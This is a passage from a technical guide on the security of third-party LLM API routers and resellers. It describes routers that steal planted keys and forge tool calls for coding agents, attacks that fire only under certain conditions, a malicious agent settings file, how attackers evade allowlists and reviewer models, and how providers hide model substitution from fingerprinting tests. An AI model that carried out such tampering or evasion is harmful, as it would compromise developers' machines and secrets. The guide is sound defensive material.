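The two routers in the second row are also among the eight in the first. One behaved normally for its first 50 requests, so a ten-request trial would have found nothing. The other acted only when the agent was running commands without asking the user and the project was written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had conditions that the researchers never met, so nine is a minimum.

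A sample of 28 paid routers is too small to show whether paying for a router makes it safer. One in 28 is 3.6%, but the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. No paid router used a planted credential, though there would be about a 30% chance of that result even if paid routers used them as often as free ones do.

Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The researchers excluded enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test OpenRouter, so a company considering Cloudflare's router can't use 9 in 428 to estimate its risk. Cloudflare has contracts with its customers and a reputation to lose, while an anonymous Taobao seller may have neither, but Cloudflare's router has the same technical access to the traffic.

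### How planted credentials reveal theft

A planted credential, or canary, is a real key that its owner never uses, so any activity on it means that somebody has copied it. The researchers passed keys for Amazon's cloud service through the routers and watched for activity. They also planted the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet containing less than $50, and somebody emptied the wallet.

Developers can run the same test before trusting a router with real work. They create a separate canary key for each router, put it in a file in a test project, and ask the agent to read the file. The key must not give access to anything valuable. If somebody uses it, the developer should stop using the router and replace every real secret that has passed through it. The test doesn't identify the thief, who could be at any of the companies that handled the request.

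An unused canary is much weaker evidence, because an operator might store keys for months, recognise the canary as worthless, or want only source code.

### How leaked keys draw in other routers

A router can expose its customers' traffic even if its operator means no harm. Some operators save money by using keys or relays that belong to someone else, who may then be able to see the traffic.

Liu and colleagues tested this by leaking one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people generated 100 million tokens with the key, and the researchers could see parts of more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

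Researchers set up poorly protected relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Other routers later sent their customers' requests through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay could have run a command on the user's machine by changing a tool call.

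Organisations that run their own routers avoid relays run by strangers, but they put all their provider keys in one place. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who broke into LiteLLM routers exposed to the internet and collected credentials. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) reports Google's finding that attackers used a LiteLLM flaw to take over other people's access to models.

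Crosley recommends treating CVE-2026-84377 as the most urgent of 11 LiteLLM flaws that a public database added on 1 October. It let anyone with an account on a LiteLLM router make the router send its provider keys to an address they chose. None of the 11 flaws is listed as affecting version 1.97.0 or later, but anyone upgrading has to avoid 1.107.0, which attackers compromised later that month.

### Checks on the developer's machine

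Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can use without help from the router or the model's provider.

A **rule-based gate** checks each command before the agent runs it and blocks downloads from domains, or installations of packages, that are not on an allowlist. **Anomaly screening** scores each tool call on features such as risky shell commands and flags unusual calls. A **tamper-evident log** records each request and answer, the router's address and a hash of the original answer. Any later change to an entry leaves evidence.

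| Defence | Forged commands stopped or flagged | Forged package names stopped or flagged | Conditional attacks flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Tamper-evident log | None; for investigation only | None; for investigation only | None; for investigation only | Not applicable |

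If an agent runs 200 harmless commands a day, the gate would wrongly block about two and the screening would wrongly flag about 13. With its false positive rate lowered to 1%, the screening caught only 43.5% of forged commands and almost no forged package names.

The gate's 100% detection rate overstates its protection, because the researchers generated the test commands themselves and used the kinds of attack that the gate's rules cover. When they simulated an attacker who knew the rules, the gate missed every sample. It is still worth having because many attackers won't know what a particular developer allows, but the allowlist needs to cover packages as well as domains.

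The log needs little storage, about 1.26 KB per entry, or 12.6 MB for 10,000 entries. The developer can't tell from it whether the router altered an answer, because they never receive the original. But after an incident, they can use it to find which sessions used the router and which secrets need replacing. The developer should remove secrets from the log and store it where the router can't access it.

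### A harder test of lists and reviewers

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested defences against a wider range of attacks. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls that ran harmful code, introduced bugs, leaked private data or tampered with dependencies. They inserted each call into three real programming tasks, making 1,200 runs for each combination of settings.

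Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls in the modes tested. One of those modes was Claude Code's planning mode, which is supposed to be read-only. That restriction is enforced by a written instruction to the model, so it can't stop a call that the router adds after the model has answered. Some agents also ask a model to review risky commands, but those review requests went through the same router. The tests did not cover modes in which a person approves each command.

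They then protected Claude Code further with a list of permitted domains and packages and a separate model that reviewed each call. The reviewer models used their providers' official addresses, so the router couldn't alter their verdicts. The ranges in the table cover four levels of attack subtlety, from replacing the whole answer to generating one whose explanation fits the malicious call.

| Defence | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
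|---|---|---|
| Permitted list | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro as reviewer | 39.8–64.4% | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash as reviewer | 39.1–62.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code as reviewer | 40.3–49.9% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus as reviewer | 50.8–64.0% | 14.9–20.4% |

The list did much worse than Liu and colleagues' gate, probably because the attacks were more varied. Of the 400 malicious calls, 123 created or edited files, and a list of domains and packages is poorly suited to judging new code. The reviewers also had a gap, because calls that edited existing files never triggered a review.

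Even the best result, 64.4%, gives limited protection against an operator who can try repeatedly. If each attempt were blocked independently at that rate, at least one of two malicious calls would get through about 59% of the time. Fu and colleagues conclude that neither approach is robust. They used only three tasks and wrote the attacks by hand, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

The reviewer also questions how practical this check is, since a developer who can reach DeepSeek's official API to check the agent's commands could usually connect the agent to it directly, without a router.

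### A router that runs in verified hardware

Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS whose operator can't read or change the traffic. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The enclave runs only the code that handles requests and answers, while the operator's ordinary server handles accounts, billing and the choice of provider account. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the code running in the enclave.

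1. **Publish.** The operator publishes the enclave's source code and build instructions, and records the release in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. **Audit and rebuild.** The user, or the user's coding agent, reads the code and builds it. The build must produce the hash that the operator published, and the user saves this hash.
3. **Verify before sending.** A small program on the user's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. It checks the code's hash, a fresh random number that prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation, and the certificate for the current connection. If anything doesn't match, it sends nothing.
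4. **Choose a destination.** The enclave decrypts the request and asks the server which provider account to use. The server answers with a name and can't supply an internet address. The enclave looks up the address in a list that is part of the verified code.
5. **Forward without changes.** The enclave sends the request to the provider over a new encrypted connection and returns the answer unaltered. It tells the server how many tokens the user consumed, whether the request succeeded and how long it took, but not what it contained.

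The order matters in the third step because a failed attestation check can't keep data secret once the user has sent it. Some other enclave-based routers let users check the attestation only after sending their data.

The trusted code is only 851 lines long, so a user can realistically review it. The researchers planted ten security faults in a small version. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. These results are encouraging, but a test with ten known faults can't show how well an agent would find a fault that a clever operator had hidden.

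AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about two. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 for a 4 MB one. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. Most users wouldn't notice these delays, since a model usually takes at least a second to answer.

In tests, AEGIS blocked forged commands, forged package names, conditional attacks and the copying of secrets, all of which succeeded on an ordinary router. These results depend on several assumptions:

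- The enclave hardware, from Amazon in this case, works as promised. Researchers have broken other enclaves by observing side effects of their computations.
- The user's review didn't miss a fault in the code.
- The provider is honest, and no certificate authority has issued a false certificate for its address.

AEGIS also doesn't disguise the size and timing of each message, so the operator can still see both. An answer normally arrives a few characters at a time, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such patterns.

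AEGIS is a prototype, and customers can't add it to a router they don't run. Its tests covered OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter, but not DeepSeek's own API. Adding DeepSeek's address would change the verified code, so users would have to check the new version. If the destination is OpenRouter, the protection ends there, because OpenRouter is itself a router and decrypts the request.

### Signed answers and direct connections

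The provider can also sign each tool call, so that the user's machine can reject any altered call. Luo and colleagues built such a system, called sign-c, which signs the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, and ties them to the request. It leaves the explanation unsigned, and it doesn't sign the answer's exact bytes because honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing, which would invalidate such a signature.

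In the tests, sign-c rejected every forged call and none of 694 genuine answers. It added 2.97 milliseconds to a median answer time of 17.8 seconds, or 0.0167%. The user's program must know in advance to expect a signature, because otherwise a router could remove it.

A signature proves that the call came from the provider, not that the call is safe. It also doesn't hide the request, so the router's operator can still copy secrets from it. Sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the content and leaves only routing information readable, such as the model's name.

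The main obstacle to signing tool calls is that the provider has to take part. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed them, and in October Crosley still described signing as a missing feature. A user's *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum asks OpenAI and Anthropic to introduce it.

Some routers also choose a model for each request or add their own instructions, and a signed answer alone can't verify those steps. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines signed answers with mathematical proofs that the router followed rules approved by an independent auditor. This added about 4.1 seconds per turn when the router chose a model each time, and 0.11 seconds when it kept the same model for the whole conversation. This method also requires the provider to sign its answers.

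| Approach | Who can read the request | Can the router forge a tool call? | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router with local checks | The router's operator and the provider | Yes, if the checks miss it | The developer |
| Signed tool calls | The same, unless the content is also encrypted | No | The provider and the developer |
| AEGIS | The verified code and the provider | No, if its assumptions hold | The router's operator and the developer |
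| Direct connection | The provider | There is no router | The developer |

A direct connection is the best choice for developers who use only DeepSeek's models and can reach its API. It removes the router and needs no new technology. Developers give up conveniences such as a single key for several providers and automatic switching when one fails. DeepSeek can still read the requests, as it can when they arrive through a router.

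A developer who needs a router should choose an operator they can identify and hold to a contract, keep secrets out of the agent's files, and approve commands by hand. They may still miss subtle changes to code, but they'll have a chance to stop an unfamiliar download.

Developers who think they have a direct connection should check which API address their agent actually uses. KIberblick reports that a group Google links to North Korea changed `.claude/settings.json` in companies' internal code repositories. When an employee opened the project in Claude Code, the file made it download malware. The same file can also set the API address, so a developer should read it before starting an agent in an unfamiliar project and check it for changes after each update.

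## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

Even with a legitimate client package and unaltered tool calls, a developer who buys DeepSeek access from a reseller may get answers from a cheaper model. Asking "What model are you?" does not reliably reveal this. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that few models could give their own name, and those that could usually gave only the family name. Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3. Such mistakes usually happen because developers trained a model on another model's output. A reseller can also dictate the answer in a hidden system prompt. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, and all three became much worse at identifying themselves.

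### Fingerprinting with LLMmap

LLMmap treats a model's answers as clues, whether or not they are true. A wrong name still helps to identify a model if it gives that name consistently and other models don't. The test has three steps:

1. **Ask.** LLMmap sends eight questions. The researchers chose them from about 50 candidates, which included questions about who made the model, harmful requests that models refuse in characteristic words, and sentences that mix languages.
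2. **Convert.** Software turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the lists into one signature. The researchers trained this network to produce similar signatures for the same model under different system prompts and settings.
3. **Match.** LLMmap compares the signature with those of known models and reports the closest.

A version of LLMmap limited to 42 known models identified the right one 95.3% of the time. Another version, which lets users add models to its database, was right 91% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 81% for models that were in the database but not in the network's training data. The 81% figure is the most relevant to V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro because they are newer than LLMmap. Before testing a reseller, the developer would have to query DeepSeek's own API and add the models' signatures to the database.

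If the real model is missing from its database, LLMmap may instead name the most similar model in it. It can also confuse a model with a fine-tuned version of that model.

### Model Equality Testing

Model Equality Testing doesn't try to name the model. It asks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer is equally likely from both endpoints. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe the method:

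1. **Collect two samples.** The developer sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted endpoint and to the reseller. In the main experiments, there were 25 prompts, each an unfinished passage from Wikipedia, and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source.
2. **Compare the answers.** For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then calculates

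   difference = average match within the trusted set + average match within the reseller's set − 2 × average match between the sets.

3. **Shuffle.** The program mixes the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference. It does this about 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a difference as large as the real one, it flags the reseller.

For example, suppose answers match at 30% of positions within each set but at 20% between the sets. The difference is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20. If both endpoints run the same model in the same way, all three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero.

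With these sample sizes, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compression and watermarking. It detected every swap to a different model except some between closely related Llama models, where the rate was about 75%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1. A mismatch could result from compression, a changed setting or another model, and the test doesn't identify which.

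### Three resellers and 24 endpoints

Zhang and colleagues found the addresses of 17 shadow APIs in code accompanying 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed venues. They then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, which they call A, E and H, and tested them between September and December 2025.

For 11 of the 24 endpoints, LLMmap's closest match was a model other than the one the endpoint named. Another three matched the right model, but their signatures were over 1.25 times as far from the database entry as the official API's signature. LLMmap's error rate in a controlled check suggests that about one endpoint would have failed if all 24 had served the models they named.

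Some mismatches were not downgrades. Two services' Gemini-2.0-flash resembled the newer Gemini-2.5-flash, and H's GPT-5-mini resembled the larger GPT-5.

The DeepSeek results were worse. The table gives the closest match for each endpoint, with the distance between the signatures in brackets.

| Sold as | Official API | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Chat (11.8) | DeepSeek-V3-0324 (19.8) | DeepSeek-Chat (21.3) | Gemma-2-9B (23.4) |
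| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Reasoner (17.0) | DeepSeek-Chat (19.0) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (21.2) | DeepSeek-Chat (22.7) |

DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner were the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning off and on respectively. Services A and H may therefore have used the right weights but left reasoning off. Customers still didn't get what they paid for. On AIME 2025, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, A's DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 percentage points below the official API, or nearly 12 fewer correct answers.

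H's DeepSeek-Chat most resembled Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, but the match was poor. It was about twice as far from Gemma's database entry as the official API was from its own, so the real model may not have been in the database. It is much clearer that H's answers differed from DeepSeek's, because Equality Testing flagged both of H's DeepSeek models, and both of A's, on every set of questions the researchers tried. E's DeepSeek-Reasoner passed both of its tests.

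E charged about five times DeepSeek's own price, while A and H charged less than DeepSeek. Paying more did not reliably get customers the right model. Across all 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy a service lost, although a sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

### When identity and quality disagree

LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash on all three services, although service A's signature was about 30% further from the database entry than the official API's. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the three services averaged about 37%, while the official API scored 83.82%. They also scored at least 40 points lower than the official API on a legal test.

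Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the genuine model but disabled or sharply limited its reasoning to save money, which could make its answers worse without changing its style. However, Equality Testing found no difference between any of the services and the official API on AIME, which doesn't fit this explanation well because reasoning should matter a great deal there. Shortened prompts or wrong settings are also possible explanations, and the published results don't settle the question.

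Testing with only one benchmark can also miss a substitution. H's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B itself on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 42.93%, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. On AIME, it scored only 3.33%, compared with 14.44% for the official model.

LLMmap matched the GPT-5 from services A and E to GLM-4-9B, another small model, but the services' AIME scores were only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 score. A model that small is unlikely to do nearly as well as GPT-5 at competition mathematics, so LLMmap may have identified the wrong substitute. Equality Testing still found that both services' answers differed from the official API's.

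Developers therefore need to test identity and quality separately, and should also test reasoning if they pay extra for it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) introduced a reasoning test called SWAP that doesn't need access to the official API. It sends the same problem to the reseller twice, once with the reasoning level the customer paid for and once with a lower one, in random order. One type of problem is to find the winning move in Nim, a game in which players take stones from heaps.

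If the reseller secretly uses the lower level for both requests, each answer is equally likely to be better, so the chance that the paid level wins seven times in a row is (1/2)^7, or about 0.8%. SWAP certifies the service once the paid level has won often enough, and it limits the risk of certifying a cheating service to 5%. The fastest certification took 14 requests, and most certifications cost less than $0.20.

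Six of the seven commercial resellers tested with SWAP failed on at least one model. Some reduced the reasoning level, while others raised it on requests for little or no reasoning, which can increase the bill. SWAP could certify only 20 of the 27 models in its main evaluation, so a developer should first check whether it works for the model in question. SWAP also can't identify the model, because a substitute may do better with more reasoning too.

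### How often the tests are wrong

To measure error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own. Three served the advertised model. The other three replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, Gemini-2.0-flash with Gemini-2.5-flash, and DeepSeek-Reasoner with DeepSeek-Chat.

The last two rows of the table use the same base-rate calculation as for weight scanners, with one endpoint in ten assumed to serve a different model from the one it names.

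| | LLMmap | Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | 3.00% | 4.67% |
| Substituted endpoints missed | 5.00% | 18.67% |
| Chance that a flag is right | 78% | 66% |
| Chance that an endpoint is substituted despite passing | 0.6% | 2.1% |

For LLMmap, the 78% comes from

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.03) = 0.095 / 0.122.

If both tests flag an endpoint, the chance of a substitution rises to about 98%, assuming their errors are independent. They may not be, because a hidden system prompt could cause false positives in both.

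Error rates in practice are probably higher than these. The researchers ran many tests, but on only six endpoints, and all three substitutes were models LLMmap could already recognize. None of the endpoints used any measures to avoid detection.

### What a determined provider can do

Cai and colleagues argue that no software test can reliably catch a provider who is trying to hide a substitution. They describe several ways to do this:

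- **Use a compressed copy.** The researchers trained text classifiers to tell models from compressed copies of themselves. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better. A compressed Llama-3-70B scored 77.84% on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.17% for the original.
- **Substitute only some requests.** When a compressed copy answered 20% of requests, Equality Testing detected it about as often as it would flag an honest endpoint.
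- **Recognise the test.** A provider can send familiar test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Some APIs also return the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, which can reveal smaller changes than the text does. But providers can withhold these probabilities, and the same model gives slightly different values on different hardware and software. The later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends verified hardware.

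A clear mismatch is a good reason to investigate an endpoint, but a pass can't rule out a reseller that carefully hides a substitution. Zhang and colleagues caught many endpoints with published tests, so some resellers evidently don't bother to hide what they do.

### Testing tool-use habits

Hidden system prompts can make an honest provider look dishonest. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by testing which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes.

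AgentProv gives the model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three email services. During training, models acquire persistent preferences among such tools. The full test sends 50 requests for each of 20 tasks and shuffles the order of the tools so that a preference for the first one listed doesn't affect the result. It then compares the choices with those of a trusted copy of the named model, using the same kind of permutation test as Equality Testing.

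AgentProv told the two models apart in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 models, and it never flagged a model as different from itself. The researchers then gave five models three different system prompts each without changing the weights, so every flag in these 15 cases was a false alarm about the model's identity.

| Test | False alarms in 15 cases |
|---|---|
| AgentProv | 1 (7%) |
| LLMmap, adapted to compare two endpoints | 3 (20%) |
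| Equality Testing | 10 (67%) |

Equality Testing flagged three of the five models when the system prompt was a single space. A customer may want to know that a provider has added a prompt, but a flag alone isn't enough evidence to accuse the provider of substituting a model. If LLMmap's false positive rate were 20%, a flag would be right only about 35% of the time in the earlier example, although 15 cases are too few to establish that rate.

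The researchers also tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter. AgentProv accepted seven and Equality Testing accepted one. Token counts suggested that five endpoints had hidden prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody outside the providers knows which models the endpoints were running.

AgentProv only partly resolves Cai and colleagues' objection. It detected substitutes instructed to imitate the original model's choices. It also detected a model fine-tuned to imitate another, but only on tasks absent from its training data. Mixing the two models evaded detection more effectively. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o for some requests, AgentProv detected the substitution if GPT-4o still answered 40% of them, but not if it answered half. A provider who recognises the test tasks and copies the right choices can also pass, so Wang and colleagues recommend private tasks that change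 regularly.

### An audit schedule

For a developer who buys `deepseek-flash` from a reseller, the tests could fit together like this:

| When | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | LLMmap | At least 24 queries |
| Before first use | Equality Testing | 25 prompts, ten answers each from both endpoints |
| Before first use | Questions from the developer's own field, with known answers | At least three sessions |
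| Before first use, if paying for extra reasoning | SWAP | 14 requests or more |
| Before first use, if the model will control an agent | AgentProv | 1,000 requests per endpoint |
| Daily, or every few thousand requests | A short identity test | About 250 requests |
| After a model update or a change at the reseller | A new baseline, then the first-use tests again | As above |

The developer should collect baseline answers from DeepSeek's official API, using the same system prompt, temperature and reasoning level as for the reseller. Ideally, the developer should collect both sets on the same day, because DeepSeek's October update to V4.1 Flash could make an honest reseller fail against answers from September. The developer should also compare two sets of official answers with each other. If the test often finds a difference between them, it is too sensitive to use on the reseller.

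The quality test needs more questions to detect smaller drops in accuracy. About 20 questions per endpoint would usually reveal a drop as large as Gemini's on MedQA. The developer would need about 950 per endpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 84% to 79%.

A reseller can look up the published LLMmap questions, so the developer should write new ones, including some based on real work, and mix them with normal traffic from the same account. Pasquini and colleagues found that ordinary prompts can also identify models accurately, but that more of them are needed. LLMmap's matching network has to be trained on the new questions first, whereas Equality Testing works with any prompts the developer sends to both endpoints.

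Tests need to be repeated because a reseller can change models after the first check. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for routine monitoring that repeatedly asks for simple choices, such as a number or a colour. Each audit uses five questions and 250 requests, and cost an estimated $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models priced. The developer can reuse the stored official answers until the model changes. In some cases, different settings alone caused the test to flag an endpoint.

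The same method can estimate how many requests a reseller diverts. If the genuine model returns 7 in 60% of its answers and the suspected substitute does so in 20%, a reseller whose answers contain 7 half the time is probably diverting a quarter of requests. Smaller shares are much harder to detect. If the reseller diverts a fifth of requests, the difference between the endpoints is a fifth as large as with full substitution, so the developer needs about 25 times as many answers to detect it as reliably.

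Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An endpoint that serves the model it names, tested daily with a 5% false positive rate, has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. After a single failure, the developer should check the settings, collect a new baseline and repeat the test with different prompts. If the endpoint fails again, a different kind of test can help show whether the reseller has changed the model or only the instructions around it.

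## Limiting the damage and responding to a finding

Some attacks will get past every check described so far. A router can behave normally for its first 50 requests, and a backdoor can stay inactive until someone enters a phrase that no tester tried. Developers can still limit the harm by isolating new models, restricting outgoing connections, using keys with few permissions and approving important commands by hand.

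### Precautions that don't depend on detection

| Precaution | An attack it limits | An attack it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| Load a new model on an isolated machine without secrets | A pickle file that opens a reverse shell | Backdoored weights whose trigger first appears months later |
| Allow connections and name lookups only to approved addresses | An agent model that sends a key to a stranger's server | A router that copies secrets, because the developer has approved its address |
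| Use narrow, short-lived keys | A fake package that steals environment variables for later use | A forged command that uses the agent's permissions immediately |
| Have a person approve consequential commands | A forged command to download a program | A one-line security flaw in code that looks correct |

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in other countries, recommends keeping outside data on dedicated, isolated systems until it passes basic security tests. Such a system is also suitable for loading a model for the first time. Afterwards, the developer should delete the test machine and take the approved copy from the original download, because any code that ran during the test could have changed the files.

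**Outgoing connections.** The data-leaking model that Haryati and Zychlinski built got past a firewall through DNS lookups. Limiting those lookups to an approved list stopped the leak, and the lookup log recorded the evidence, though a log helps only if someone reads it or sets up alerts. A server that runs V4 Pro from local files can work without outgoing connections, but a coding agent usually needs a package index and a code host. Malicious code can send data to any approved address that accepts uploads, as the fake Llama model did when it uploaded stolen secrets to Hugging Face.

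**Narrow, short-lived keys.** Akamai (2026) reports that the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM used a Trivy token three weeks after stealing it. A one-day expiry would have made the token useless by then, but it might not have helped in October, when the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours. Limiting what a key can do helps even when the thief acts quickly. If an agent only needs to read one code repository, its key shouldn't be able to change that repository or open any others.

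**Human approval.** According to CyberScoop, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies, says that a person should approve an agent's high-impact actions and that the system's designers should decide which actions those are. Letting the agent decide is risky because a backdoored model could classify its own command as harmless. Sensible candidates for approval include deleting data, sending money, publishing anything and changing permissions. The list should be short, since people who see hundreds of requests a day will stop reading them. An automatic gate can handle routine commands.

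The agencies also suggest considering lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. A script that asks DeepSeek for a summary and saves the answer doesn't execute tool calls, so a router can falsify the summary but can't run a command.

### Keeping keys out of the text a model sees

When a developer pastes a GitHub token into a chat so that an agent can open a pull request, the token becomes part of the conversation, which the program resends with every later request. The token may also end up in logs and saved histories.

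A vault avoids this by storing the token outside the agent's environment. The agent asks for a connection by name, such as "GitHub", and writes its request without a token. A separate program adds the token after the request leaves the agent's environment, and only if the request is going to GitHub's address.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic data service. They evaluated 16 security probes across the two experiments and wrote down the expected result of each in advance.

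All 16 gave the expected result. The agent's code logged in to GitHub successfully, although the researchers found no token in its environment variables, its own copy of the request or the usual places on disk. When the code sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, the replies contained no token either. When it called OpenAI's API, which the vault had no connection for, OpenAI replied that the key was missing. The GitHub login matters because a machine with no internet access would also have leaked nothing.

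The connection to FRED failed because the vault was set up to put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but storing a key safely evidently doesn't ensure the connection is set up correctly.

Sixteen probes of one product can't show how often vaults fail, and they didn't cover redirects or a connection whose approved destination had turned malicious. That last case matters for routers because, although a vault can keep a GitHub token from a router, it will send the router the DeepSeek key if the developer has set the router as the destination for DeepSeek requests.

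The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. These scores are their own judgements, not measurements. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent allowed to delete a repository can still do so through the vault without seeing the token.

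### After malicious code has run

In May 2026, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through PyPI and npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. Developers who immediately revoked a stolen key, the obvious response, could lose their files. VentureBeat reports that the worm published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes and reached 403 versions of 172 packages within 48 hours.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* explains that the worm left behind a program that checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen token still worked. Once the token stopped working, the program deleted the user's home directory. Akamai describes the same trap, and SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports it in another set of attack tools. The safer order is:

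1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from the network and, if possible, suspend it so that nothing keeps running. Shutting it down also works but loses the contents of its memory.
2. **Copy the disk.** Do this without starting the machine's operating system, and before deleting anything.
3. **List the exposed keys.** Datadog Security Labs recommends assuming that any machine that installed the malicious LiteLLM or Telnyx versions has lost all its credentials. LiteLLM includes SSH keys, database passwords and anything in configuration files. Secrets that a build system hides in its logs count too, because Mini Shai-Hulud could read them from memory.
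4. **Replace the keys from a clean machine.** Start with any that can publish software, since PyPI notes that attackers use these to compromise more packages. Revoke each old key as well as creating a new one.
5. **Rebuild the machine.** Uninstalling the package did not remove Mini Shai-Hulud, which added itself to the project's settings for Claude Code and the editor VS Code. Check those files before copying a project to the new machine.
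6. **Search for other copies.** Look for the same package or file in build systems, Docker images and colleagues' environments, and check what anyone has done with the exposed keys since the code first ran.

Isolating the machine should take minutes, because the thief can use the keys until someone revokes them. If nobody can reach the machine to isolate it, revoking a key to a company's production systems is usually worth the risk of losing one laptop's files, especially if they are backed up.

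The response is much shorter if the code ran on an isolated test machine without secrets. There are no keys to replace, so the developer can save the file as evidence and delete the machine.

### After a router tampers with traffic

There doesn't seem to be a published response guide for this case, but most of the advice on replacing keys still applies.

1. **Stop the agents.** Isolate any machine on which an agent ran commands without approval, in case one of them installed something like Mini Shai-Hulud. Change the API address everywhere, including in project settings files.
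2. **Revoke the keys.** Cover the key for the router account, any DeepSeek key that the router forwarded, and every secret in the files or command output that agents sent through it.
3. **Review the commands that ran.** Use records from the agents' machines, such as command histories, installation logs and file changes. Don't rely on the agent's explanations, which the router could have rewritten. Go back to the first day of use. If a command ran unfamiliar code, follow the steps for a malicious package.
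4. **Review the code that agents wrote.** Passing tests isn't enough, as the altered Django fix showed. For code that handles passwords, permissions or user input, it may be quicker to discard the agent's changes and repeat the work over a direct connection.

If a reseller only substituted a cheaper model, there may be no forged commands to find. The developer should still revoke its keys, but most of the work will be redoing any results that depended on the model the reseller claimed to provide.

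### After a scanner flags a model's weights

Most alarms from weight scanners could be false, so a flag justifies suspending use of the model temporarily, but not concluding that someone has attacked it. Suspending the model is most urgent if it controls an agent.

1. **Preserve the file.** Save the exact weights, any adapter and the chat template, along with their hashes, the account name and the commit ID. Record the scanner's version, its settings and the suspected trigger. The online copy may disappear or change.
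2. **Repeat the test.** Run the same prompts with and without the suspected trigger on an isolated machine, giving the model the tools it normally has. Then try a different kind of scanner.
3. **Compare the model with the publisher's copy.** If a file claims to be DeepSeek's original but its hash differs, discard it and download the real one. If the hash matches, whatever the scanner found is also in DeepSeek's release. For a fine-tuned or compressed copy, check whether the original reacts to the trigger too.
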